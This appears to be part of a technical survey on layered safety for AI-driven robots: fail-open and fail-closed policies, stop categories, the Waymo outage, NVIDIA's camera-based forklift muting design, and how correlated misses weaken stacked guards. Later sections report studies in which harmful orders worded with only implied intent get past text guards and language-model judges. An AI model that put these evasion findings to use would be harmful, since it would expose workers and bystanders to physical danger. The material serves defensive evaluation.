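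Other quantities besides delay can drift after engineers have set the distance. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which the reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, the brakes weaken and the sensor uncertainty increases. The required distance rises by 0.96 metres to 2.86. The weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of this and the slower reaction for only 0.16. A robot that still kept 2 metres away would be 0.86 metres too close, yet every message would arrive on time and no watchdog would react. The cart therefore needs to measure its own braking as well as its network delays.

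### The price of stopping every time

At the 0.4% timeout rate from the previous section, a strictly fail-closed cart would stop about every 41 seconds, or 87 times an hour. If every stop latched and a worker needed 30 seconds to reach the cart and reset it, the cart would spend 42% of its time waiting.

Without the latch, the cart would lose only about a second per stop to braking and speeding up again, roughly 2% of its time. But it would start moving by itself 87 times an hour, often near people who had just watched it stop.

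Engineers could let the cart ignore a single late verdict and stop only after two in a row. If timeouts were independent, two in a row would occur only about once every three hours. But timeouts tend to come in bursts, when the radio signal is weak or the server is busy, so the cart would stop more often than that. Waiting for the second verdict would also delay the stop by another 165 milliseconds, during which the cart would travel 0.51 metres.

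Failing open, which means carrying out an order when no verdict arrives in time, does little harm if timeouts are scattered. If the server's guard already misses 5% of hazards and timeouts let another 0.4% pass unchecked, the total rises to about 5.4%. But during an hour-long outage, the same rule would leave every order unchecked, and an attacker who could delay messages could choose which orders went unchecked.

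The cart can also slow down and continue under its own shield. At 0.5 metres per second, it needs 0.62 metres to stop safely in front of an approaching person, compared with 2.35 metres at full speed. Neither distance includes delays or allowances.

| Response to a missing verdict | After one late verdict | During an hour without the server |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | The cart continues with one unchecked decision | The cart works normally, with every decision unchecked |
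| Fail-closed with a latch | The cart stops until someone resets it | The cart does no work |
| Slower motion under the shield | The cart slows briefly | The cart finishes approved steps slowly and starts no new ones |

The last row of the table combines two rules because the shield cannot replace the server's semantic guard. The cart may finish a step the server has already approved, since the shield can check the motion, but it may not begin another without a verdict. When verdicts return, the cart can speed up automatically because it never looked switched off. Waiting for a few seconds of steady contact first would keep its speed from changing every time the signal drops or returns.

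*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* follows a similar approach without the slowdown. With only its shield, the paper's simulated arm ran out of permitted motions and had to use its fallback in 11% of episodes, compared with 8% when it also had the ranking. The difference could be due to chance. The study recommends publishing the fallback rate next to the collision rate, because a robot can have few collisions simply by moving very little.

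The work a robot loses by stopping depends on how it stops and restarts. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated an industrial arm for 15,000 seconds next to a person whose movements they had recorded. A conventional controller, which could only slow or halt the arm on its fixed path, completed 41 laps of the task. A controller that could also steer around the person completed 994, although it strayed far from the planned path. The arm was reacting to a person, not a missing verdict, but a cart that could only halt would lose work in much the same way.

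When Parma and colleagues' controllers cannot find any safe motion, they brake as hard as the motors allow. The version designed to stay near the planned path resumes the task automatically once the arm is close enough to the path again. Resuming automatically is reasonable after a brief calculation failure, but a stop that protects a person in the robot's way would still need a latch.

Slowing down can also add more production time than stopping. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common method that uses two zones around the robot. The robot stops when a person enters the inner zone, and its speed rises steadily with distance across the outer one. With boundaries at 1 and 3 metres, it would move at half speed when the person was 2 metres away. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026),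 a single stop zone that grew and shrank with the robot's speed added 11% to production time. This was less than a conventional method that adjusted speed to distance added, probably because a wide outer zone slows the robot for people who never come close. A cart loses little time if it slows for a fraction of a second after a late verdict, but on a poor network it might spend most of the day in slow mode.

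### When stopping is dangerous

Machine-safety engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under control and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop brakes it but leaves the power on. Any of these may work for a cart with an empty arm. If the arm is holding a drum and the gripper opens without power, a category 0 or category 1 stop would drop the drum.

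The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has separate sections on loss of power, holding a position, and moving a robot without its motors. The last may be the only way to free someone pinned by an unpowered arm. Hartmann and colleagues list "monitored standstill" among the standard's newly defined safety functions. It lets a robot stay powered while a safety controller checks that it does not move, so an arm can keep holding its load.

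A walking humanoid falls over if it loses power. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", because machine safety has long assumed that a machine without power is harmless. In a conventional emergency stop, two monitored switches cut the power. One such Siemens reference design is calculated to fail dangerously about 7 times per billion hours. The G1 instead has to stand and balance, which requires power, sensors and a working control program. No one has established how often that program fails, so engineers cannot calculate a failure rate for the whole cell, however good the light curtain and safety controller are.

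Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's halt to a category 1 stop. Category 2 seems closer, since the robot needs power to stay standing.

Such a robot may topple if it brakes too abruptly, so a faster stop is not always safer. If one foot is in the air, it usually has to finish the step first. The G1 took 0.3 to 1 second to stop after receiving the command. Ding and colleagues put the longest total response at about 1.1 seconds, during which a person walks 1.76 metres, more than the length of the cell's shorter side. Their total appears to use the normal wireless delay. With the full 192 milliseconds that the watchdog allows, the response would take almost 1.3 seconds and the person would walk about 2 metres.

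Existing standards are little help with balancing robots. According to the proposal for a new one, which the British standards body BSI published, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots and ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of their moving about. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is to cover industrial robots that, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It was still a committee draft in June 2026. A second part, on installing such robots in workplaces, is to follow.

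Stopping can also be dangerous because of where the robot is. A cart that halts in a fire door blocks the way out, and one that halts with the drum above the heater creates the hazard the guard was meant to prevent. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, therefore argues that engineers should define an approved exit state for each action, which is the condition the robot should end up in if it loses permission partway through. Industrial standards for machine states, such as PackML and ISA-88, may already define some of these exits, but engineers should check which actions they cover.

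Gill-Lakhowal also separates a loss of permission from a fault. A cart whose verdict has expired still has working brakes, motors and sensors, so it can make a short, controlled exit, which a cart with a failed motor may not be able to do. If permission ends while the arm is lifting the drum, the cart could lower the drum to the floor. If the cart is in a doorway, it could drive clear slowly before stopping. The shield would still have to check these movements, and if someone were standing beyond the doorway, the cart would have to wait where it was.

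These exits have to run without the server, since the cart will often need them when the server doesn't respond. The server could approve each step together with its exit, so that the cart never starts an action without an approved way to end it. Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behavior with the plan. Engineers should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors. Interrupting the cart only in an empty aisle would not test the exits it needs in the doorway or with the drum half-lifted.

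### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs driverless cars that normally make their own decisions but can ask people at a remote centre for help. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many of the cars needed outside confirmation at once. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

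Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The outage affected nearly a third of the city and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

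The backlog may not explain every stalled car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had also knocked out cellular networks, which the cars would need to reach the remote centre. Waymo's account does not mention the networks and gives no figures for how many cars stalled or how long they waited. Axios also warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be a danger after an earthquake or during a fire.

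Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. They worked in smaller outages but failed when one event affected many cars at once. The same could happen in a warehouse. Suppose 100 carts each need a supervisor's confirmation once an hour, and each confirmation takes 30 seconds. One supervisor can give 120 an hour and will usually keep up. If a power cut makes each cart request confirmation after every ten minutes of work, 20 working carts will fully occupy the supervisor, and the other 80 will be waiting at any given time. A fallback that ends with a call to a person, like the last step in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, needs enough people to handle the worst hour.

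Standing still was also a poor safe state for a car in traffic. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published a comment noting that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so staff might have to free certain cars before others could move. That is difficult if the remote centre handles each car separately. Carts in a narrow aisle could block each other in the same way, and resetting them in the order of their requests might free none of them.

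Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported Waymo's statement that the update would give its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. Waymo also planned to improve its emergency procedures. The cars will then depend less on a timely remote answer, but a wrong decision at one of these junctions is also less likely to get a second check.

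## NVIDIA's camera-based safety system for forklifts

In June 2026, NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, a collection of hardware and software for robot safety. It includes the Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint, a reference design that companies can adapt to their own sites. Fixed cameras film the workplace, a computer in the building interprets the video, and a small program sends commands to the robot. NVIDIA calls this "outside-in" safety because the sensors are outside the robot. The documentation is unusually detailed and includes sample code and the lengths of many timers, but it mostly describes how the system should behave and contains few measurements of how well it works.

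The main example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. NVIDIA explains in its launch post that a forklift's own sensors can mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, so the forklift slows to a crawl or stops. To prevent this, the blueprint temporarily switches off the forklift's protection inside the trailer, which machine-safety engineers call muting. A muted forklift could crush anyone in the trailer, so the blueprint first uses the cameras to check that no people are inside or near the entrance.

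### From the camera to the forklift

Suppose a worker walks towards a trailer while a forklift is inside it. An engineer has already marked a zone in front of the trailer's gate and drawn a virtual line, called a tripwire, across the entrance. The perception software detects and tracks people and forklifts in the video. It reports an event when a person or forklift crosses the tripwire or when a person is in the zone.

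The zone gives the system time to react. In the simulated warehouse described in NVIDIA's *Test Scenarios*, it extends 4.7 metres from the tripwire. A worker who enters at the far edge and walks straight ahead at 1.6 metres per second reaches the trailer in 2.9 seconds. The forklift's protection should be working again by then.

A second program, the input monitor, checks the same video for signs that a camera has become unreliable. According to NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)*, the monitor first records each camera's normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, detail and colour. It can then detect a blocked or fogged lens, poor focus, unusual lighting or a lost video stream. It treats a camera as untrustworthy until the camera has delivered a series of healthy images, and changes a camera's status only when a condition persists.

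The events then go to the event integrator. Two cameras may both report the worker, so the integrator scores how similar their events are:

similarity = 0.4·time + 0.4·place + 0.2·attributes

Attributes include the object's type and speed. With the standard settings in NVIDIA's *SEI Configuration*, the integrator merges two events if they score at least 0.4. It still passes on unmatched events, so one camera is enough to report the worker.

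The decision maker tracks whether the forklift is in the trailer, how many people are in the trailer, and whether anyone is in the zone. The sample code in NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* mutes the forklift's protection only if the forklift is in the trailer, nobody else is in there, and nobody is in the zone. When the worker steps into the zone, the last condition fails and the decision maker sends an "unmute" command. The command has a sequence number and a checksum, and the forklift's receiver acknowledges it.

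Companies can run the decision maker on an ordinary server or on IGX Thor, NVIDIA's computer for industrial robots. IGX Thor has a safety island with its own power supply and clocks, where the decision maker can keep running if the main processor crashes. NVIDIA says in a product brief that the island's protection against random hardware failures is compatible with SIL 3, the second-highest of the four safety integrity levels in the IEC 61508 standard.

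However, the island depends on the main processor for communication. In the setup in NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide*, the perception software and the event integrator run outside the island, and a program on the main processor relays the island's decisions to the forklift. If that program crashes, a correct command from the decision maker to unmute the protection will not reach the forklift.

The safety programs need very little computing power. NVIDIA's *Runtime Profile* gives measurements for an IGX Thor with three cameras and the decision maker running on the main processor. Together, the safety programs used about 7.5% of one processor core, while everything on the computer, including the perception software, used about four and a half of its 14 cores. The profile does not include the time between a worker stepping into the zone and the forklift reacting, so it does not show whether the system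 can meet the 2.9-second limit.

### What muting gives up

Muting breaks the restrict-only rule because it lets the server lift a limit that the forklift's own protection has set. It also removes the second layer of protection while it lasts. If the cameras miss a worker, the forklift's scanner may still detect the person, but the muted function will not stop the forklift.

Accepting this is reasonable in a trailer because the onboard protection works poorly there, and workers may be tempted to climb in and free a forklift that keeps stopping. A trailer also usually has only one entrance, which the cameras can watch. The decision maker mutes the protection only after the forklift has crossed the tripwire, and restores it when the forklift comes out.

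But the rule depends on an accurate count of the people inside. The cameras may not see the whole trailer clearly, and NVIDIA's *Interpreting the Report* warns that even a forklift can disappear from view deep inside. The decision maker therefore adds one to its count when a person crosses the tripwire to enter and subtracts one when a person crosses it to leave.

A single missed crossing can make the rule fail. Suppose the worker enters the zone, which restores the protection, and then walks into the trailer without triggering the tripwire. The zone is now empty and the count is still zero, so the decision maker mutes the protection with the worker inside. The perception software checks the zone in every video frame, so an error about the zone may last only a moment, but an error in the count can last until someone corrects it. NVIDIA's test targets reflect this difference, requiring at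 least 95% for zone events and 100% for tripwire events.

A company could reduce the danger by limiting the forklift's speed while its protection is muted. According to NVIDIA, the decision maker can adjust a robot's speed or stop it, as well as mute its protection. Loading would take longer at the lower speed, but a worker the cameras had missed would have more time to get out of the way.

NVIDIA's second example only adds limits. Cameras measure the distance between a person and Digit, a humanoid robot made by Agility. The server orders Digit to slow down when the person is between 1 and 2 metres away and to stop when the person is within 1 metre. As long as Digit's own protection stays on, a camera failure removes only these added limits.

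The distances in this example are short. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers the last metre in about 0.6 seconds, but the G1 humanoid in the Siemens cell sometimes needed a full second to stop. The example runs on a synthetic dataset, and NVIDIA labels it a preview.

### When part of the system fails

In the forklift system's safe state, the onboard protection is back on. The forklift may then crawl or stop in the trailer, but it no longer relies on the cameras to detect people. This is sensible because the forklift needs the server only for speed. But if the protection is muted when something fails, restoring it takes either a command from the server or a timer on the forklift.

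Five kinds of fault make the decision maker enter the safe state and stay there:

- It loses the heartbeats from the gateway, the program that passes it events.
- The event integrator reports a fault.
- It has gone too long without fresh decision data.
- The sequence of messages from the gateway is broken.
- The input monitor has marked all safety-relevant cameras as invalid.

The decision maker then repeatedly sends "unmute" and an error code to the forklift. The guides also describe faults with weaker effects. The table gives the reactions with NVIDIA's standard settings.

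| Fault | Time before the system reacts | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| One camera becomes unreliable | Until the monitor confirms that the problem persists | The decision maker ignores events from that camera |
| An event is more than 1 second old | None | The integrator marks the event as stale |
| The gateway stops | About 20 seconds | Safe state |
| The program that collects camera events stops | About 250 seconds | Safe state |
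| The forklift does not acknowledge a command | 3 seconds | The decision maker logs a warning |
| The connection to the forklift breaks | 54.5 seconds | The sample receiver reports a fault |

#### Bad cameras and missing events

NVIDIA's documents differ on what happens when one camera fails. According to the launch post, an alert from the input monitor makes the decision maker reactivate the forklift's protection. According to the *Integration Guide*, which describes the actual code, the decision maker discards events from an invalid camera and enters the safe state only if every safety-relevant camera is invalid.

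Discarding an event is safe if the event would have led to muting, but not if it was a warning about a person. Suppose only one camera covers a corner of the zone, and its lens fogs up. The camera may still detect a worker in that corner, but the decision maker will ignore the event and leave the protection muted. If the network delays a tripwire event for more than a second and the decision maker ignores it as stale, it also never counts the person. The decision maker already receives the status of every camera, so a company could avoid the problem with the fogged camera by programming the decision maker to unmute whenever any camera fails.

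In 3D mode, the system has the opposite problem. The perception software combines several cameras into a single view from above, and every event carries the group's name instead of a camera's. If one camera becomes unreliable, the input monitor still detects this, but the system does not mark the group's events as untrusted, so the decision maker could act on a wrong position from that camera. The decision maker still enters the safe state if all the cameras fail.

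For 3D mode, NVIDIA recommends relying on the input monitor and another program, the perception monitor, which checks whether the perception software is working. But NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe the perception monitor as a preview that "must not be used to trigger a safe state". When the perception monitor reports a fault, the decision maker logs new events without acting on them, so if the protection was already muted, a report of a worker in the zone would not restore it.

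A complete loss of camera events can be even harder to detect, because it looks the same as an empty loading area. If the program that collects the events has trouble receiving them, it logs the error, waits 100 milliseconds and tries again. It silently drops messages it cannot read. The *Deployment Guide* is inconsistent about longer interruptions. One part lists a persistent loss of connection as a reason to report a software failure, but another says the program does not report receive errors this way.

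The decision maker's freshness timer may not help either. The event integrator sends the decision maker a status message every 5 seconds even when there are no events, and these messages may keep the timer from running out. The guides do not give the timer's length.

If the event-collecting program crashes, the integrator waits for 50 missed heartbeats, or about 250 seconds, before it reports a failure. NVIDIA suggests a limit of three to five missed heartbeats for steady connections, which would shorten the wait to 15 to 25 seconds. Even 15 seconds is five times as long as the worker needs to cross the zone.

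#### Losing contact with the forklift

The sample receiver on the forklift's side counts missed heartbeats from the decision maker. The first miss comes once 5 seconds have passed without a heartbeat, and every further 5.5 seconds of silence adds one more. By default, the receiver reports a fault after ten misses:

5 + 9 × 5.5 = 54.5 seconds

A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 87 metres in that time. The sample commands in the guide raise the limit to 100 misses, or about nine minutes. NVIDIA advises companies to use this setting only for demonstrations and to keep the default in production.

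Some other timers are shorter, but they don't solve this problem. The decision maker detects a missing acknowledgement after 3 seconds but only logs a warning, and NVIDIA notes that other safety measures are then necessary. The 20-second timer for the gateway runs on the server side, so the "unmute" command it triggers would have to travel over the broken connection.

The receiver is sample code that simulates the forklift's side of the system. A real forklift would need its own safety controller, which could react much faster. The watchdog in the Siemens cell, for example, waited at most 192 milliseconds. NVIDIA's guides do not specify a time limit for the forklift's controller, so the company that installs the system has to choose one.

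The safest approach would be to make the permission to mute expire unless the server keeps renewing it. With a 300-millisecond expiry, a worker could walk only about half a metre before the forklift's protection began to come back. The controller would also have to reject permissions that arrive late. This is harder when the decision maker runs on the safety island, because its commands then have no valid timestamp. The forklift could use the sequence numbers to reject repeated or out-of-order commands, but it could not use them to determine how old a command was.

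#### Returning to normal

Once the decision maker enters the safe state, it stays there even if the fault disappears. The sample receiver prompts an operator to say whether it is safe to return to normal. If the operator types "release", the decision maker checks whether any of its five kinds of fault is still present. If so, it rejects the request and repeats the "unmute" command. Otherwise it accepts the request, sends one more "unmute" command and resets its internal state. The protection stays on until the conditions for muting are met again.

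The decision maker can check itself for faults, but it can't check the loading area. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to make sure that the forklift is outside the trailer and the zone, and that nobody is in either, before they release the system. The reset probably also sets the count of people to zero, so if a worker were still in the trailer, the decision maker would treat the trailer as empty the next time the forklift drove in.

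NVIDIA's *Deploy the Safety Core* states that an operator must release the safe state, but the sample receiver can trigger the release automatically. When it restarts and contacts the decision maker, it sends a release request. The decision maker rejects the request if a fault is still present, but if the fault has gone, it returns to normal without anyone having checked the trailer. A company that uses this code should remove the automatic request so that a restart cannot replace the operator's check.

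### Tests, inspection and adoption

NVIDIA provides a simulation for testing the system. According to *Closed-Loop Testing*, the warehouse, forklift and workers are virtual, but the perception and safety software is the same as in a real installation. A reporting tool compares the true positions of the people and the forklift with the system's decisions, and scores whether the alarm started (unmuting) and ended (muting) at the right moments. NVIDIA treats a low unmuting score as critical to safety and a low muting score as a false-alarm problem.

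The tool does not count a miss when a person is outside the cameras' view. This makes software faults easier to find, but a high score does not show that the cameras cover the whole loading area, so a company has to check coverage separately at its own site. The tool is a preview and scores only tests that run entirely in software, although NVIDIA's latest release supports tests with the safety programs running on a real IGX Thor.

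NVIDIA also designed and validated the trailer example for only one forklift, according to its *Known Limitations*, which was written for an earlier release. If a second forklift enters the area, the system may not reliably send each command to the right vehicle. In the worst case, it could mute the protection of a forklift that is working among people.

According to NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety*, the German testing and certification company TÜV Rheinland inspected the trailer example as a safety concept, which is a plan for how a design will control its hazards. The inspection is useful evidence about the plan, but it does not certify a particular forklift, set of cameras or warehouse. NVIDIA also runs an accredited inspection lab, but a company that uses it still needs a separate certification body to approve its finished system.

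Version 1.3 of the software is an early-access release, and NVIDIA warns that some of its features are not ready for production. Companies can read and extend the published source code under NVIDIA's own licence, which is not an open-source licence, although NVIDIA's website calls the blueprint open source.

Agility, the best-known robot maker that NVIDIA names as a Halos user, has adopted a different part of Halos from the forklift system. NVIDIA reports that Agility is building IGX Thor and the Halos operating software into its own system for detecting people. On its website, NVIDIA presents Agility's Digit robot as an example of "inside-out" safety, which relies on sensors on the robot, so Agility's decision is not evidence that the forklift system works.

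NVIDIA claims that the trailer example offers higher throughput and more reliable safety coverage than onboard sensors alone. Its launch post gives no figures from a working warehouse to support either claim, such as trailers loaded per day or the share of workers the cameras missed.

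## How much protection a second layer adds

While the forklift's own protection is muted, a worker's safety depends on the cameras alone. The protection lost depends on how many of the cameras' misses the forklift's scanner would have caught. In general, a second guard helps only with hazards that the first one misses.

Suppose the server's guard misses 5% of hazardous orders and the robot's guard misses 10%. If their misses are independent, the robot's guard catches 90% of what the server's guard misses, and 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of all hazardous orders get past both. Out of 1,000 hazardous orders, 5 would get past both guards, compared with 50 if the server's guard worked alone.

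In practice, two guards often miss the same orders, for example because both rely on the same blurred image. The correlation *r* between their misses measures this overlap. It is zero when the misses are independent and rises as they coincide. With miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share of hazards that both guards miss is:

m(both) = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

For these two guards, the square root is about 0.065. With r = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.065, or about 3.8%.

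| Correlation *r* | Hazards that both guards miss | Of the 50 hazards that the server's guard misses, the robot's guard catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 45 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 38 |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 12 |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 0 |

The last row shows the highest correlation possible with these miss rates. At that correlation, the robot's guard misses everything the server's guard misses, so it adds no protection.

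A second guard still adds false stops. If the robot's guard wrongly stops 2% of harmless orders and the server's guard 1%, together they stop about 3%. In a warehouse with 1,000 harmless orders and one hazardous order a day, adding the robot's guard causes about 20 more false stops a day. If the guards' misses are independent, the robot's guard prevents one hazard every 22 days and causes about 440 false stops in that time. At r = 0.5, it prevents one every 81 days and causes about 1,600.

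### Hardware faults with a shared cause

Engineers have long had to estimate this overlap for hardware. IEC 61508, the standard behind the safety integrity levels, uses the beta factor (β), which Yang (2026) defines in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* as the probability that a common cause disables the other channels too. A channel is a complete path from a sensor to the switch that stops the motors.

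Suppose a channel develops a hidden fault once every 50 years on average, and engineers test it once a year. The failure rate λ times the test interval T is then 0.02. Just after a test, the channel almost certainly works. Just before the next one, the chance that it has failed is about 2%, so the average over the year is:

One channel: λT / 2 = 0.01

With a second channel and fully independent faults, the average chance that both have failed is (λT)² / 3, or about 0.00013. If β is 0.1, however, a tenth of the faults disable both channels at once:

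Two channels: βλT / 2 + ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 = 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011

The second channel cuts the probability of failure by a factor of about 9, compared with 75 if the channels failed independently. Shared causes account for nine tenths of the remaining risk, so a third channel would lower the probability only to about 0.0010. Halving β, the fraction of failures that come from shared causes, would lower it to 0.0006, for instance by giving each channel its own power supply. The full calculation in IEC 61508 also covers repair times and faults that self-tests detect.

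With several channels, engineers must also choose how many have to signal a stop before the robot stops. The table assumes that each channel misses 5% of hazards and has a 2% false-stop rate, and that all errors are independent.

| Voting scheme | Misses | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 5% | 2% |
| Two channels, either can stop the robot | 0.25% | 4% |
| Two channels, both must agree to stop it | 9.8% | 0.04% |
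| Three channels, any two can stop it | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Three channels, any one can stop it | 0.01% | 5.9% |

Two-out-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error. But if all three channels miss the same hazards, the system still misses 5%. Voting also lets two channels override a third channel's stop signal, which a restrict-only design does not allow.

A shield and a semantic guard should each be able to stop the cart alone, because voting makes sense only among channels that check the same thing. If the shield calculates that the cart can no longer stop in time, the semantic guard's approval of the order is no reason to keep driving.

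### Two identical boards

In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a camera-based guard on two identical, inexpensive computer boards. "Edge" in the title refers to these boards rather than to an edge server, and they connect directly to the robot's control system. A language model helped turn the machine-safety standard ISO 13849 into a rule about distance at the design stage, but it is not used while the robot is running.

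Each board detects people in the camera images, works out their distance and independently decides whether the robot must stop. In tests of 10,000 cycles, a decision took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average and 58 at most. The boards also exchange heartbeats and measure each other's supply voltages, so that each can detect a fault in the other. The researchers then deliberately caused four kinds of fault.

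| Fault | Time to detect it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| A board's heartbeat stops | 52 ms | 39.6 s |
| The AI processor hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| The supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 39.5 s |
| A sensor fails | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |

The healthy board keeps monitoring while the other restarts. The restart takes 40 seconds, during which the robot has only one channel, and the design assumes no second fault occurs. The limit for a failed sensor is two seconds because a shorter one would raise false alarms over brief glitches. A person can walk 3.2 metres in those two seconds, so the other board needs a working view of the same area.

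Identical boards cannot protect against an error they share. They run the same detection model, so if one board misses a worker bending down behind a pallet, the other probably will too, while the heartbeats and voltages stay normal. If the distance rule is wrong, both boards will enforce the wrong distance. For such errors, β is close to 1. This weakness led Sha and his colleagues to replace identical copies with different programs in the 1990s.

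The fault tests measured how fast the boards reacted, but not how often they missed a person. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested two more semantic checks, for unfamiliar objects and unusual behaviour, on a separate workstation. These averaged 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The researchers present the system as a path toward Category 3 of ISO 13849, in which a single fault must not remove the protection, but they do not claim certification.

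### Two language models, or a language model and a rule list

Semantic guards misjudge actions far more often than their hardware breaks, so overlap between their misjudgements matters more than overlap between their hardware failures. Yang measured the overlap in misjudgements for guards that check software agents, which are language-model programs that run commands and change files. The test used 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. One guard was a list of 174 text patterns, and four were language models acting as judges.

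In one pair of judges, each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. The rule list missed 13.4% on its own, but combined with one of the judges it missed only 1.3%, almost exactly what would be expected if their misses were independent.

Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would give the same protection:

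n = ln m(both) / ln √(m₁m₂)

The example guards, with miss rates of 5% and 10% and a correlation of 0.5, are together worth 1.24 layers. When Yang counted only a firm "block" as a catch, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule list plus a judge was worth 1.9 to 2.1. All six pairs of judges missed the same actions significantly more often than chance would predict, even the three that combined an OpenAI model with one from Anthropic.

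A guard's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of how much protection it added as a second layer. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule list's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that the judges had missed as a group. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions by itself, but caught a few that groups of three judges had let through. A robot maker who picks the two guards with the best individual scores may therefore get a worse pair than by testing combinations.

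The judges could also refer an action to a person, and five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral counted as a catch. On a robot, a referral protects people only if the robot waits and someone answers. Answers can be slow, as the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars in San Francisco showed.

These results come from written test actions, and nobody adapted the actions to get past the guards. Yang's rule list also had an advantage because its developers had used many of the same actions to improve it. It missed 53% of actions from areas it did not target. A warehouse rule list that omits solvents would do no better with the drum, even if its misses were independent of the other guard's.

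### Orders that only imply the harm

A harmful order may describe an ordinary task and leave the danger implied. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested guards on such orders in a simulated kitchen. They took five simple tasks, such as turning on a stove or putting cream cheese in a bowl, and added reasons for doing them without changing the tasks or the objects.

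Each harmful reason came in three wordings. In the first wording of one example, the speaker says that the cat settles on the stovetop whenever the family leaves the kitchen and should learn to stay off it, then asks the robot to turn on the stove. The second adds that the hot surface will burn the cat's paws. In the third, the speaker says they want to burn the cat's paws. A harmless version of similar length served as a control.

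The tests used 51 reasons and three text guards that were set to flag 1% of harmless chat messages. People labelled a sample of the same instructions without knowing which wording they were reading.

| Reason given with the order | People who recognised harmful intent | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | Task done and no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
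| Harm implied | 82% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 87–95% |
| Harm stated as a fact | 96% | 33% | 0% | 2% | 66–97% |
| Harm announced as the goal | 100% | 92% | 98% | 94% | 3–11% |

The last column gives the range across the three guards for runs with the VLA π0.5, which completed 95 to 97% of the tasks regardless of the reason added to the order. A second model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed none of its 560 runs with an added reason, including harmless ones, because it could not handle the extra sentence. Someone who tested only harmful orders might mistake these failures for caution.

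Stacking the three guards would hardly have helped with implied harm, because Llama Guard caught only 3 of the 51 orders and the other two caught none. Even fully independent layers add little protection when each misses almost everything. Karne and Balaji also tried a monitor that reads the internal activity of π0.5, and it flagged 6 of the 51 orders (12%). If Llama Guard missed all 6, the four guards together would still have caught only 9.

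Stricter settings caught more of the implied-harm runs but also flagged more harmless instructions. The researchers adjusted the guards' settings using 71 harmless robot instructions. When the guards wrongly flagged 1 to 3% of these, the robot still carried out 50 to 90% of the implied-harm runs without a flag. At a 10% false-alarm rate, that range fell to 13 to 62%.

Guards can appear strongly correlated because some orders are harder than others for every guard. In the same figures, WildGuard missed 67% of the orders over all three harmful wordings, and Qwen3Guard missed 68%. If their misses had been independent, both guards would have missed 46% of the orders. They both missed at least 66%, because blunt orders were easy for both and the others were hard for both. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which measured seven safeguards for chat models, found that differences in difficulty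 accounted for 71 to 83% of the overlap between pairs, depending on the method. Yang's estimate for software agents was lower, at 32 to 62%.

The kitchen study covers only one simulated scene, and a language model wrote the reasons. Warehouse workers seldom explain their orders at such length, and they seldom want to hurt anyone. But the order about the drum, like the indirect orders, doesn't mention the danger, which in this case is a fire.

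### Guards that repeat the model's own refusals

Many robots have another possible layer, because the language model that plans their work can refuse an order. A guard in front of the planner adds protection only when it catches orders the planner would have carried out. Karne (2026) measured this for chat models in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, using 647 harmful requests in three wordings.

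Google's Gemma 4 model answered 12 of the requests when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect. The guards were also weaker on indirect requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests but 15% of the indirect ones. It caught 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused and only 4% of those that Gemma answered. The best of the four text guards caught 55% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

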